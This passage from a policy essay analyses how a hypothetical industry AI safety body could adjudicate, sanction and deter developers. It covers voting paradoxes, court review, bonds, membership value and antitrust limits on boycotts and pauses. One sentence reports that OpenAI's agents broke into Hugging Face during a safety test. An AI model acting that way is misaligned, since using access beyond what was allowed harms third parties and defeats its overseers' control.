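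Thomas would also separate the staff who investigate developers from those who design the tests. Someone who wrote the biological test might be reluctant to admit that its instructions were unclear. They might also be a witness, if Birch had asked them in February whether its own test would be acceptable. The separation is less complete at the top, where the same board would approve the rules and hear appeals about them. A majority of independent governors would reduce the problem, but industry governors would still hear cases against their competitors unless they stood aside.

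### When the order of voting decides the case

An unbiased panel can still reach contradictory conclusions. Suppose a retired judge, a biologist and an engineer hear Birch's case. They agree that SAFA should punish Birch only if the rule applied to the model and Birch broke the rule.

| Panelist | Did the rule apply to an update? | Did Birch's own test fall short? | Punish Birch? |
|---|---|---|---|
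| Judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biologist | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each panelist's view is consistent. Yet the panel finds, each by two votes to one, that the rule applied, that Birch's test fell short, and that Birch should go unpunished. Birch therefore loses if the panel votes on the first two questions and draws the conclusion from the answers, but wins if it votes only on the outcome.

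Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no voting method can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent set of views from each panelist, gives every panelist equal weight and treats every question in the same way. A panel that votes on the two questions and derives the conclusion from the results avoids the contradiction because it no longer treats the conclusion like the other questions.

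The US Supreme Court faced the problem in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). Justice Anthony Kennedy thought a murder suspect's confession was admissible, which would have meant upholding the conviction. But a majority had found that the confession was coerced, so Kennedy accepted that finding and cast the deciding vote for a new trial.

SAFA should choose its voting method before any case begins, because anyone who chose it after hearing the panelists' views could choose the result. Voting question by question produces a decision with coherent reasons, but it can lead the panel to punish a member whom most panelists would acquit. It also rewards tactical voting, since the engineer could get Birch acquitted by voting insincerely that its test was good enough.

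Voting on the outcome seems fairer when a case could end in a penalty. SAFA could still record the votes on each question. Other developers would then learn from Birch's acquittal that two of the three panelists thought the rule covered updates, and SAFA could reword the rule before the next case.

### Appeal and publication

Either side in a FINRA case can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, which can also take up a case on its own initiative. According to Achievable, an exam-preparation site for brokers, the council can increase a penalty as well as reduce it, which should discourage weak appeals. A firm that loses there can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

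SAFA would have no agency above it. Its founders could provide for an appeal to outside arbitrators, chosen by a method that neither SAFA nor the accused controls. Arbitration would be fairly quick and private. It would also be nearly final, because American courts set aside an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, evident bias or a decision beyond the arbitrator's powers.

FINRA records its decisions in the Central Registration Depository, its database on firms and brokers. It also publishes disciplinary actions on its website, according to Achievable. Its panels consult earlier decisions, according to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*, so a firm can look up how FINRA has applied a rule before. If SAFA kept its decisions as confidential as Google wants audit reports to be, Cedar would not know whether its next update needed the test, and outsiders could not check whether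 SAFA treated Alder as strictly as Birch.

Most of the secrecy is unnecessary for a decision of this kind. SAFA could publish the rule, the finding, the votes and the reasons, and withhold the test questions and anything that would help an attacker. Timing is more difficult, because publishing before an appeal could damage Birch's reputation over a finding that the arbitrators later overturn, while waiting would leave customers uninformed for months. A short notice that Birch had appealed would be a reasonable compromise.

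### What a court would check

If Birch sued, an American court would usually be reluctant to decide for itself whether the test was adequate. It would focus more on whether SAFA had followed its own rules, acted in good faith, and given Birch notice of the charge and a fair chance to answer it. In 1974 the California Supreme Court held that a society of orthodontists owed notice and a chance to respond even to an applicant it had turned away, because membership was a practical necessity in the profession. All three of SAFA's founders have their headquarters in California. Fair procedure would also help SAFA defend itself in an antitrust case.

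English courts have developed similar rules through cases on racing. In 1989 the Aga Khan's filly Aliysa won the Oaks, but her urine sample contained a substance that the body makes from camphor, a prohibited substance. The Jockey Club's disciplinary committee disqualified her and fined her trainer £200. The Aga Khan applied for judicial review, the procedure by which English courts supervise public authorities.

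The Court of Appeal refused judicial review in December 1992. Sanders and Tidmarsh (2025) reprint most of the judgment in *Rosamund Smith Semi-Final Respondent E-Bundle*, a collection of papers for a student moot. Sir Thomas Bingham accepted that the club regulated "a significant national activity" and that nobody could take part in British racing without agreeing to its rules, but he found that its powers came from those agreements, not from government. Lord Justice Hoffmann added that the Aga Khan did not need judicial review because his contract with the club included an implied duty to run disciplinary proceedings fairly. If the club had broken that duty, he could ask a court to declare the decision ineffective and to stop the club from acting on it.

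The judges distinguished the club from the City of London's takeover panel. The panel also had no direct basis in statute, but the government had chosen to rely on it and had built it into its own system of regulation, so courts could review its decisions as those of a public body. The Irish Supreme Court reached a different result in *O'Connell v The Turf Club* (2015), holding that the decisions of Ireland's own racing authority, which began as a private association, were open to judicial review.

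The difference between contract and public law may matter less than it seems. In *Modahl v British Athletic Federation Limited* (1997), Lord Woolf saw no reason why the standard of fairness should be lower under a contract than in public law. According to LawInSport's *How public law principles balance the power of sports governing bodies*, English courts have "side-stepped" the divide by reading public-law principles into private contracts.

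Courts have also left regulators wide discretion. The jockey Graham Bradley challenged a disqualification that the Jockey Club's appeal board had already cut from eight years to five. He lost in the High Court in 2004 and again on appeal in 2005. The High Court described its role as "supervisory," according to 5RB's summary of the case, and the appeal judges wrote in *Bradley v The Jockey Club* that trade regulators were usually "far better placed than the court" to judge how serious a breach was. The same year, in *Flaherty v National Greyhound Racing Club Ltd*, the Court of Appeal reversed a trial judge who had overturned the stewards' decision to fine a greyhound trainer £400, because it found neither real nor apparent bias.

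If courts treated SAFA this way, Birch would have little chance of winning by arguing that the panel had misjudged its test. It would have a much better chance if it showed that a panelist owned shares in Alder, or that SAFA had withheld the logs it based the charge on. Even then, Birch might win only a new hearing, not damages. In *Wright v The Jockey Club* (1995), a jockey who had been refused a license sought damages for lost earnings, and the court held that the club owed a duty to act fairly but no additional duty of care.

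Developers outside SAFA would be in a weaker position than Birch. Hoffmann conceded that a court "may not find it easy" to help someone who has no contract with the body that harmed them. If SAFA publicly declared Cohere's models unsafe, Cohere could not argue that SAFA had broken a promise to hear it first, and would have to sue for defamation or under antitrust law.

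## Sanctions and how large they can be

If the panel finds that Birch skipped the biological test, SAFA has to choose a sanction, and Birch has to decide whether to accept it or leave. Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals for a supervised AI body. Birch's freedom to leave sets a rough limit on how large a sanction SAFA can impose.

### From a private warning to expulsion

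SAFA could issue a private warning on its own. A warning has little immediate effect on Birch, but it starts a record, and the rules could set a heavier sanction for a second breach. A warning suits late paperwork better than a skipped test.

SAFA could also publish a finding against Birch without imposing any other sanction, if the membership agreement allowed it. Otherwise Birch might sue for breach of confidence. Birch's advance consent would also give SAFA a good defense against a defamation claim. The harm to Birch depends on how much its customers and investors care. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026 and promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French group CeSIA complained that the agreement had no strong means of enforcement. Publicly naming companies that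 break such promises would be the easiest way to strengthen enforcement.

Thomas would leave lighter sanctions, such as extra testing and stricter monitoring of repeat offenders, to the industry body. The supervising agency would concentrate on major violations that called for suspensions or large fines. SAFA would have to handle major violations itself. Extra testing works only if the member hands over its model, but it can be expensive for the member. If being first to market is worth $50 million a week to Birch, two more weeks of tests before its next release would cost it $100 million. An eight-week delay would cancel out the head start it gained by skipping the test.

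SAFA might need a court to collect a fine, but it could more easily withdraw a certificate. If SAFA registered its seal as a certification mark, trademark law would let it stop former members from displaying the seal. In the United States, a challenger can have such a mark canceled if the owner sells the kind of product it certifies, or refuses to certify products that meet its standard. SAFA should therefore own the mark rather than leave it with a founder.

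A body also has to be willing to use its labels. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but it labeled none in the first year. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities litigation, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients may benefit from criticism of FINRA, but SLCG based its count on public records.

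To suspend a release, SAFA would need Birch's cooperation, a court order or a cloud company's help.

SAFA could expel Birch on its own, but it would then have no say over Birch's next model, so expulsion is more useful as a threat. It is also the most severe sanction SAFA has, since a member facing anything worse can resign.

### What a court would enforce

If Birch refused to pay a fine, SAFA could sue for it. It could also go to the arbitrators named in the agreement and ask a court to confirm their award, which would then have the force of a judgment. SAFA could then collect from Birch's bank accounts without a statute of its own.

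A sanction could be unenforceable if it is too large. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, sets out the usual rule on sums that parties fix in advance. The sum must be reasonable in light of the "anticipated or actual loss" and the difficulty of proving that loss (Trans-Lex, *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*). Courts treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. The Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) quoted this rule and explained that the drafters had revised it in 1979 to match the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on sales.

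SAFA loses almost nothing when Birch skips a test. The other developers lose sales, and the public bears some extra risk. The agreement should therefore make every member a party to the promise and explain how the fine, for example $50 million for each week of early release, reflects their losses. Those losses are hard to prove, which helps justify a fixed sum. A court would probably not enforce a flat $2 billion fine for any breach, whether a late form or a skipped test.

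Competitors that received the money would have a reason to want Birch convicted. SAFA would have a similar incentive if it kept the money, since an $800 million fine would cover a $60 million annual budget for more than 13 years. Thomas notes that FINRA faces the same complaint because it spends the fines it collects. A panel with no stake in the money would reduce the problem, whoever received it.

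A court might not treat a membership fine like any other fixed sum in a contract. In 1967 the US Supreme Court held that federal labor law did not stop a union from suing members to collect fines of $20 to $100 for crossing a picket line. Five years later it held that a union could not fine workers who had resigned from the union before they went back to work. Both decisions interpreted a labor statute, so neither would govern SAFA, but much the same distinction would arise for SAFA between a member that breaks a rule and a former member that does something the rule forbids.

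English law is more favorable to the party imposing the penalty. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed in a free car park, although the overstay had cost the parking company nothing. The court found that the company had a legitimate interest in making drivers leave on time and that the charge was not out of all proportion to that interest. If English law governed SAFA's agreement, SAFA could argue that its interest in preventing untested releases was much stronger.

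Arbitration might also help a large fine survive a court challenge, because courts can set aside an award only on narrow grounds, and a mere mistake of law is not one of them. A court could still refuse to confirm an award that clearly violated public policy.

An injunction would be more useful than a fine if SAFA could get one in time. A judge would order Birch to keep its promise not to release the model, and Birch would risk punishment for contempt if it disobeyed. SAFA would generally have to show that it was likely to win, that money could not repair the harm, and that an order was fair to Birch and in the public interest. It would have a decent argument about the harm, since damages cannot undo a biological attack. But SAFA would have to know about the release in advance. If members had to give 30 days' notice of each release and attach their test results, SAFA would have time to go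 to court.

### The ceiling on a sanction

Let G be what a member gains by breaking a rule, p the chance that SAFA catches it and finds it in breach, and S the cost of the sanction to the member. Breaking the rule brings in G and costs p × S on average, so the sanction deters the member only if

p × S > G.

Now let V be the value of membership and B the bond. A member that refuses the sanction and leaves loses both, so it will refuse any sanction that costs more than the two together:

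S ≤ V + B.

It follows that a rule can deter a breach only if p × (V + B) is greater than G.

This result depends on three assumptions. Companies are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome. They can leave without paying anything beyond the bond. A company that breaks a rule keeps the gain even if SAFA catches it.

In Birch's case, suppose the gain from skipping the test, G, is $400 million, or $50 million for each of the eight weeks. SAFA has an even chance of catching Birch, so the sanction would have to exceed $800 million to deter it. But membership is worth $500 million to Birch and there is no bond, so Birch would leave rather than accept a sanction above $500 million. Skipping the test therefore costs Birch at most $250 million on average, for a net gain of at least $150 million.

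SAFA could repair the rule by raising p above 0.8, raising V above $800 million, or requiring a bond of more than $300 million. It could also combine smaller changes, as in the last row of the table. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and G is 400 throughout.

| Change | p | V | B | Sanction must exceed | Largest sanction Birch would accept | Is Birch deterred? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
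| None | 0.50 | 500 | 0 | 800 | 500 | No |
| Better detection | 0.85 | 500 | 0 | 471 | 500 | Yes |
| More valuable membership | 0.50 | 850 | 0 | 800 | 850 | Yes |
| A bond | 0.50 | 500 | 350 | 800 | 850 | Yes |
| Some of each | 0.65 | 550 | 100 | 615 | 650 | Yes |

Raising p above 0.8 is hard, because SAFA has to discover the breach and then persuade the panel. Even with a 90 percent chance of each, p would be only 0.81.

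The formula gives the largest sanction a body could impose, which may be more than it chooses to impose. FINRA's ceiling is very high because expulsion does a firm so much harm, yet Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, has said that its fines are too low. According to Kahn, Bennett believes some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. On his account, p × S is less than G for those firms, although FINRA could make S much larger. This is one former official's view, but he was in a good position to know.

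Relaxing the assumptions changes the result, sometimes in SAFA's favor. A company that particularly fears a large loss would comply under the threat of a smaller sanction. A company about to run out of money might gamble on an early release however large the sanction, because it would have little left to lose.

If a court would collect a fine even after Birch left, leaving would no longer be free. A collectible fine of $400 million would raise the ceiling from $500 million to $900 million, which is enough because the break-even point is $800 million. But if Birch thought SAFA had only a three in four chance of collecting, the fine would count for $300 million, and the ceiling would be exactly $800 million.

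Ordering Birch to suspend the model would not raise the ceiling, because Birch can leave to avoid a suspension, just as it can to avoid a fine. An injunction could raise it, because a court can hold Birch to a promise it made as a member. If an injunction took away the whole gain whenever SAFA caught Birch, skipping the test would bring in only $200 million on average. A sanction a little above $400 million would then be enough, and Birch would accept it rather than give up a membership worth $500 million. But the injunction would have to arrive within two weeks of the release. After that, Birch would have made more than $100 million, and even a $500 million sanction would be too small.

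### Bonds

With a bond, SAFA already has the money when a dispute starts, so Birch is the one that has to go to court to get it back. A bank could provide the same protection with a letter of credit, which is a promise to pay SAFA on demand.

The rule against penalties also applies to bonds. Under the Restatement, a bond term that makes money payable as a penalty is unenforceable to the extent that the amount exceeds the loss. If the other members lost $400 million in sales because of Birch's early release, SAFA could probably justify keeping a $350 million bond. If they lost only $50 million, Birch could sue for the other $300 million.

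A large developer could afford to post a bond. Suppose SAFA invested Birch's $350 million bond in government securities paying 4 percent and passed on the interest. If Birch could have earned 10 percent by investing the money in its own business, the bond would cost it $21 million a year. A startup with a research budget of $400 million could not spare $350 million, so SAFA would have to set each bond by the developer's size, or by the sales it stood to gain from an early release.

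Members would also worry about losing a bond by mistake. If SAFA had a 2 percent chance of wrongly imposing an $850 million sanction after each release, the expected cost would be $17 million per release. Heavier sanctions therefore make membership less attractive unless the panel is very accurate.

SAFA would need to hold the bond for some time after a member left, so that Birch could not release the model and withdraw its money the next day. But no ordinary bond would stop Birch from resigning first, waiting out its notice and then releasing an untested model. It would have broken no rule, so it would get its bond back and lose only V. Preventing this requires V alone to be greater than G. In the example, V exceeds G by $100 million, so Birch would rather cheat than resign. A bond above $300 million would deter it from cheating as well.

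### Raising the value of membership

Protection from lawsuits is probably the most valuable benefit a government could attach to membership. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission that would license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The private body would audit each developer once a year and could revoke the immunity for noncompliance. The immunity would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

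If Birch faced a 2 percent chance each year of a $10 billion judgment over misuse, full immunity would save it $200 million a year on average. Two years of that would raise V from $500 million to $900 million, enough to repair the rule. Ball also describes weaker versions, including one in which immunity would cover only incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. That would be worth much less to Birch, because the judgment it most feared would be above the threshold. If a catastrophe would bankrupt Birch anyway, Birch will not give up much for protection against a debt it would never have paid.

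Developers do have lawsuits to worry about. Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, Duball reports. OpenAI faces a class action because its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. 李 writes that the break-in happened during a safety test. Ball's immunity would not have helped OpenAI, because it excludes harm from a developer's own use of its models. It also excludes claims under statutes, and the plaintiffs sued under a computer fraud law.

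Legislatures decide whether to grant this immunity, and SAFA might not qualify for it. Ball would license only bodies that had shown their independence from industry, which would be difficult for one that three developers designed and paid for. He also wants several bodies to compete. If Birch could move to another body for $50 million after SAFA expelled it, the immunity would add only $50 million to the value of SAFA membership.

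Ball proposes to deal with lax competitors through a collective penalty. The commission could revoke the license of a body that it found had ignored breaches, and every developer the body had certified would then lose its immunity. This would give Alder a reason to avoid a body that was lenient with Birch. Thomas objects that the plan also allows niche bodies with few members, where peer pressure would be weak. A body might also be tempted to hide a serious breach that it had missed, since admitting it could end all its members' immunity.

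The executive branch could act more quickly through federal purchasing. Thomas suggests that, even before Congress passes a law, it could buy only from developers that comply with the industry body's standards, once CAISI has approved those standards. This would matter most to developers with large government contracts and hardly at all to one that sells mainly to consumers. A later administration could also drop the condition. Foreign governments could add a further incentive by accepting SAFA's tests in place of their own, as Google proposed for models verified by its supervised body.

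Insurers could charge SAFA's members less or refuse to cover non-members. They have had real influence in the nuclear industry, but the sums available are small for this purpose. According to Thomas, the whole pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, while a single commercial aircraft carries $750 million to $2 billion of cover. If a $500 million policy cost Birch $25 million a year, a 20 percent discount for membership would save it $5 million a year. Insurance would matter more if customers or the law required Birch to have it.

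Insurers might also struggle to judge whether a developer was safe. Thomas notes that cybersecurity insurers took decades to reduce their customers' risks, and did so mostly by requiring familiar precautions such as prompt software updates. This suggests that an insurer could more easily make Birch secure its servers than judge whether Birch's biological test was adequate.

Cloud companies and chipmakers could impose the strongest sanction, because a developer without computing power cannot train a model or serve its customers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could require cloud customers to remain in good standing with SAFA. Enforcing that condition would lose them revenue, and a joint decision to cut off a competitor could break antitrust law. The condition would also affect developers unequally, because Google, Meta and xAI have their own data centers. Google also designs its own chips, while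 Meta and xAI buy chips from Nvidia. SAFA should not rely on Nvidia's help, because Jensen Huang reportedly opposes the government's plan.

SAFA itself would control access to shared information about threats, such as new ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Ball argues that developers need an intermediary because they risk breaking antitrust law if they share this information directly. Access would be valuable, but perhaps not worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and members of the Frontier Model Forum already have another way to share information. Withholding threat information from Birch would also leave Birch's users less safe. SAFA should probably warn everyone about urgent dangers and reserve other benefits, such as early access to new tests, for members.

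The value of SAFA's certificate depends on whether customers require it. If a bank or hospital bought only certified models, Birch would lose the sale as soon as SAFA withdrew its certificate. Browser makers have this kind of power over the companies that issue website security certificates. Hassabis expects the title of Frontier Lab to carry prestige, but Birch could make up for lost prestige through advertising more easily than it could replace a lost contract.

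Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments established in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Noncompliance meant blacklisting in the financial markets, so the standards were not voluntary in practice. SAFA could also publish a blacklist, but the task force had government backing. Banks that ignore the task force's warnings must answer to regulators, whereas a company that ignored SAFA's blacklist would answer to nobody unless something went wrong.

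### Licenses for safety officers

A sanction too small to deter a company may still deter one of its employees, such as a safety officer. Thomas would license these officers to sign off on tests, which would make them personally accountable and give them a credential they could take to another employer. Each developer would designate its own officers, and they would form a standing committee across companies that could report new risks directly to the body's board. He models the committee on one at NERC, the power grid's standards body.

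Suppose Birch's safety officer would get a $200,000 bonus if the model came out on time, and would lose $3 million in future pay if they lost their license. With a 50% chance of being caught, signing a false statement would cost the officer $1.5 million on average. The officer should refuse to sign, even though Birch as a company would gain from skipping the test.

A license also gives the officer a respectable reason to refuse. "I would lose my license" is easier to say to a chief executive than "I don't trust you," and the committee would give the officer colleagues outside the company to consult. Thomas compares this to the support that lawyers and actuaries get from their professional bodies.

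Birch could undermine this sanction by compensating the officer. A $5 million payment would cover the loss of a license and would be trivial compared with a $400 million gain. Birch could also release the model without a signature, or give the job to someone more willing to sign. The license is therefore most useful when managers are cutting corners without an explicit decision from senior leadership, because the officer's refusal forces someone senior to take responsibility.

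Losing a SAFA license would also be a weaker sanction than losing a FINRA registration. A broker whom FINRA bars cannot work for any member firm, but an officer who lost a SAFA license could work for a developer that had never joined, or take another job at Birch. Members could agree not to employ unlicensed people in safety roles, but agreements among competitors about whom to hire carry antitrust risks. To be fair to officers, SAFA should revoke a license for a knowingly false signature, not an honest mistake. Otherwise, executives could pressure an officer into signing and then let the officer take the blame.

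### A developer far ahead of the others

In the example, an early release was worth $400 million. It could be worth far more to a developer with a large lead, particularly if the new model could help build the next one. If G were $10 billion and p were 0.5, V and B together would have to exceed $20 billion. Even if SAFA were certain to catch the breach, their total would have to exceed $10 billion.

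Membership would probably also be worth less to the leader, because it would learn little from its competitors' tests and many customers would buy the best model available with or without a certificate. The leader might not even need to release the model, since it could use it internally to speed up its own research. Internal use would be much harder for SAFA to detect. With a one in ten chance of being caught, V and B would have to exceed $100 billion. A rule requiring tests of internal models would depend heavily on employees willing to report a breach.

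The founders could partly prepare for this by posting bonds in their own shares instead of cash. If one founder pulled ahead, its share price would probably rise, and so would the value of its bond. A bond of 1% of the shares in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $10 billion. The founders would have to agree to this before they knew who would be ahead, because the eventual leader would have little reason to sign later. A court might still limit what SAFA could keep to the loss caused by the breach.

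A slowdown coordinated by a standards body, as Hassabis suggests, would be hardest to achieve in this situation because the leading developer would be giving up the most. If that developer refused, SAFA would need either an injunction based on a promise the developer had made years earlier or suppliers willing to lose one of their largest customers. Without either, SAFA would need a government that could make membership compulsory.

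## When punishing a rival breaks antitrust law

Birch would lose far more if Alder and Cedar persuaded cloud companies to stop serving it than if SAFA only published a finding. But a group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with a company or get its suppliers to cut it off, can be illegal under antitrust law even if the company broke a sensible rule.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. An article on Lawfare describes the two tests courts usually apply.

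Some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between competitors, do so much harm and so little good that courts condemn them as illegal per se, without further inquiry. The plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed and caused its loss. If a court put a boycott of Birch in this category, SAFA could not defend the boycott with evidence that the model was dangerous.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects. The plaintiff must show substantial harm to competition in some market. The defendants can answer that the agreement also helps competition, for example by letting them offer a product that none could offer alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit, or that the harm outweighs the benefit. Most plaintiffs fail to show substantial harm, so the choice of test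 often decides the case.

### How the Supreme Court has treated private punishment

The guild in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941) had many of the enforcement tools that SAFA would need. Dress designers were angry that cheaper manufacturers copied their designs, which the law did little to protect. The guild's 176 member manufacturers made more than 60 percent of the women's garments that sold wholesale for $10.75 or more. They refused to sell to shops that stocked copies, and about 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, ran a tribunal with an appeal stage, audited its members' books, and fined members who sold to a blacklisted shop.

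The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the guild to stop and refused to hear evidence that the scheme was reasonable. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in an opinion by Justice Hugo Black, who objected that the guild had made itself a private government, with its own laws and courts. Even if copying had been unlawful, he wrote, the manufacturers could not punish it with a boycott. SAFA could point out that its rules protect the public, whereas the guild's protected its members' sales. But SAFA's tribunal and appeal process would not protect it, just as the guild's did not protect the guild.

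*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) involved a self-regulatory body that federal law required to police its members. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, did not belong to the exchange but relied on private telephone lines to firms that did. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines and refused to tell Silver why. The Court held that a collective disconnection would ordinarily be illegal per se. The exchange's statutory duty might have excused the disconnection, but it could not justify punishing Silver without notice or a hearing. SAFA has no such statutory duty, so it could not use that excuse even if it gave a rival a fair hearing.

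*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the most awkward precedent for a safety body. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider that argument because the rule of reason covers only effects on competition, and Congress had already decided that competition was good. Justice John Paul Stevens added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would effectively repeal the Sherman Act. He accepted that some ethical rules promote competition and can be lawful.

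SAFA would therefore need to describe its benefits in terms of competition. It might argue that customers cannot judge a model's safety themselves and that a common test lets developers compete on safety. That is a reasonable argument for a test, but it doesn't justify a rule whose only benefit comes from developers competing less.

The Court made it easier for private bodies to expel members in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled Pacific Stationery without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative's warehouse at the same prices as members, but it lost its share of the profits, which had been worth about $10,000 in 1978. Pacific argued that the expulsion was a boycott and illegal per se. The Court held that the lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion illegal, and that the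 per se rule would apply only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something retailers needed to compete. It sent the case back for a lower court to weigh the expulsion's effects.

This creates a problem for SAFA, because members will accept large sanctions only if membership is valuable. Suppose membership is worth $500 million. If that value comes from protection from lawsuits, an expelled developer can still sell its models. If it comes from the fact that no bank will buy an uncertified model, expulsion shuts the developer out of a market. The two kinds of benefit deter a breach equally well, but the second carries much more antitrust risk.

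### Sports federations in European law

SAFA's founders also sell in Europe, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "decisions by associations of undertakings" as well as agreements. SAFA therefore could not avoid Article 101 by calling a sanction its own decision rather than an agreement among its members. The leading cases on sanctions imposed by private bodies come from sport, where federations write the rules and decide who can compete.

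David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen, two long-distance swimmers, tested positive for the steroid nandrolone after finishing first and second in a 1999 race. Swimming's federation banned them for four years, which an arbitration court reduced to two. They complained that the anti-doping rules broke competition law. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice held that sporting rules are not exempt from competition law, but it ruled against the swimmers. A restriction can be lawful if it is inherent in pursuing a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary, and the swimmers had not shown that the nandrolone limit was too strict.

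This reasoning is more favorable to SAFA than *Professional Engineers*, since a rule's aim need not be competition. However, the Court limited it in *International Skating Union* (2023). The union threatened skaters with bans, at one time for life, if they took part in events it had not authorized. Two Dutch speed skaters complained after a company planned a competing event in Dubai. The union organized its own competitions, so it had a reason to keep competitors out, and its rules did not limit its discretion with clear and objective criteria. The Court upheld the finding that the rules had the object of restricting competition. It held that the more lenient test from the swimmers' case does not apply to such rules.

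SAFA's founders would have the same conflict of interest as the skating union, because they would sell models while helping to decide which other models were acceptable. Published criteria and proportionate penalties would help them in Europe, but would not be a defense in the United States if a court considered the boycott illegal per se. The European Commission can fine an association up to 10 percent of its members' combined worldwide sales if the breach relates to their activities. If the association cannot pay, it must ask its members for the money.

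### Publishing a failed test or withdrawing a certificate

SAFA would face little antitrust risk if it published a truthful report that Birch's model had failed a test. The American Academy of Ophthalmology once issued a press release calling an operation for nearsightedness experimental, and surgeons who performed the operation sued. A US appeals court ruled against them in 1989 because the academy had only expressed an opinion and had not stopped anyone from performing the operation or paying for it. The same reasoning would apply to SAFA, as long as its members did not also agree on how to treat Birch in response to the report.

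Withdrawing a certificate is riskier but still fairly safe. Under *Northwest Wholesale*, a court would ask how badly Birch needed the certificate. If most customers didn't care about it, Birch would have little chance of winning. If all customers required it, Birch could try to show that SAFA's test was biased or that SAFA had certified a worse model from Alder.

The risk rises sharply when suppliers of something developers need, such as computing power, promise to sell only to certified developers. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a heater manufacturer alleged that the American Gas Association had refused its seal of approval after tests that the manufacturer's competitors had influenced. It also alleged that gas utilities belonging to the association had refused to supply gas for the manufacturer's heaters. The Supreme Court held that these allegations described an illegal boycott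 and that the manufacturer did not have to show harm to the wider public.

### A joint refusal to supply computing power

A cloud company that dropped Birch for its own reasons would not violate Section 1, because a company acting alone makes no agreement. SAFA could not rely on cloud companies to drop Birch on their own, so it would probably want a promise from each in advance. That promise would be the agreement Birch would have to prove.

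SAFA might reply that a cloud company supplies Birch rather than competing with it. The Supreme Court held in 1998 that the per se rule for boycotts applies only to agreements that include direct competitors. But the founders compete with Birch, and Google would be both a rival developer and a supplier. If the founders arranged for Google, Microsoft and Amazon to cut off Birch together, Birch would have few other suppliers to turn to, and the case would look much like *Radiant Burners*.

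The founders could reduce the risk by letting each cloud company read SAFA's finding and decide for itself what to do. They could also limit the cutoff to the model that failed and end it when that model passes. Neither measure would remove the risk, and the first would make the sanction less certain to work.

### An agreed slowdown

A slowdown is the hardest of the four acts to defend. The other three punish a developer that broke a rule and leave its competitors free to take its customers. A slowdown restricts every developer, including those that have passed every test, so customers cannot turn to anyone else. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes it as a restriction on output, since competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products. Courts ordinarily treat such agreements as illegal per se.

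Antitrust enforcers have treated agreements to delay a technology as restraints of trade. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the case ended in a settlement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a safer one, but under *Professional Engineers* an American court may not be allowed to consider that difference.

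The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers are told and stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once safety thresholds are met. If each developer decided for itself whether to pause, under public pressure alone, there would be no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact would be very risky. In an intermediate version, each developer would sign a separate contract with a shared auditor that ran the tests and triggered the pauses. This is more defensible than a formal pact, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

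The developers would also need to commit themselves, notify one another, check compliance and punish anyone who cheated. Felstead points out that these features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but it would not reassure a developer that its competitors had stopped.

The founders could defend a delay more easily under antitrust law if they tied it to a test instead of a date. If every developer had to finish a biological test before release, one that invented a faster test could release its model earlier, so developers would still compete to become safe sooner. A fixed eight-week delay for everyone would remove that advantage. A test requirement could still become a disguised slowdown if the founders chose tests that took months longer than necessary.

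Felstead also gives the best argument for treating AI differently. The possible harms are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who buy nothing from the developers, so a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. The European Commission lent some support to this view in 1999, when it allowed washing-machine manufacturers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefit. But those models made up only about a tenth of sales, and the manufacturers kept competing to sell better ones, whereas a pause at the frontier would hold back the better AI models.

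### The lawsuit over a slowdown

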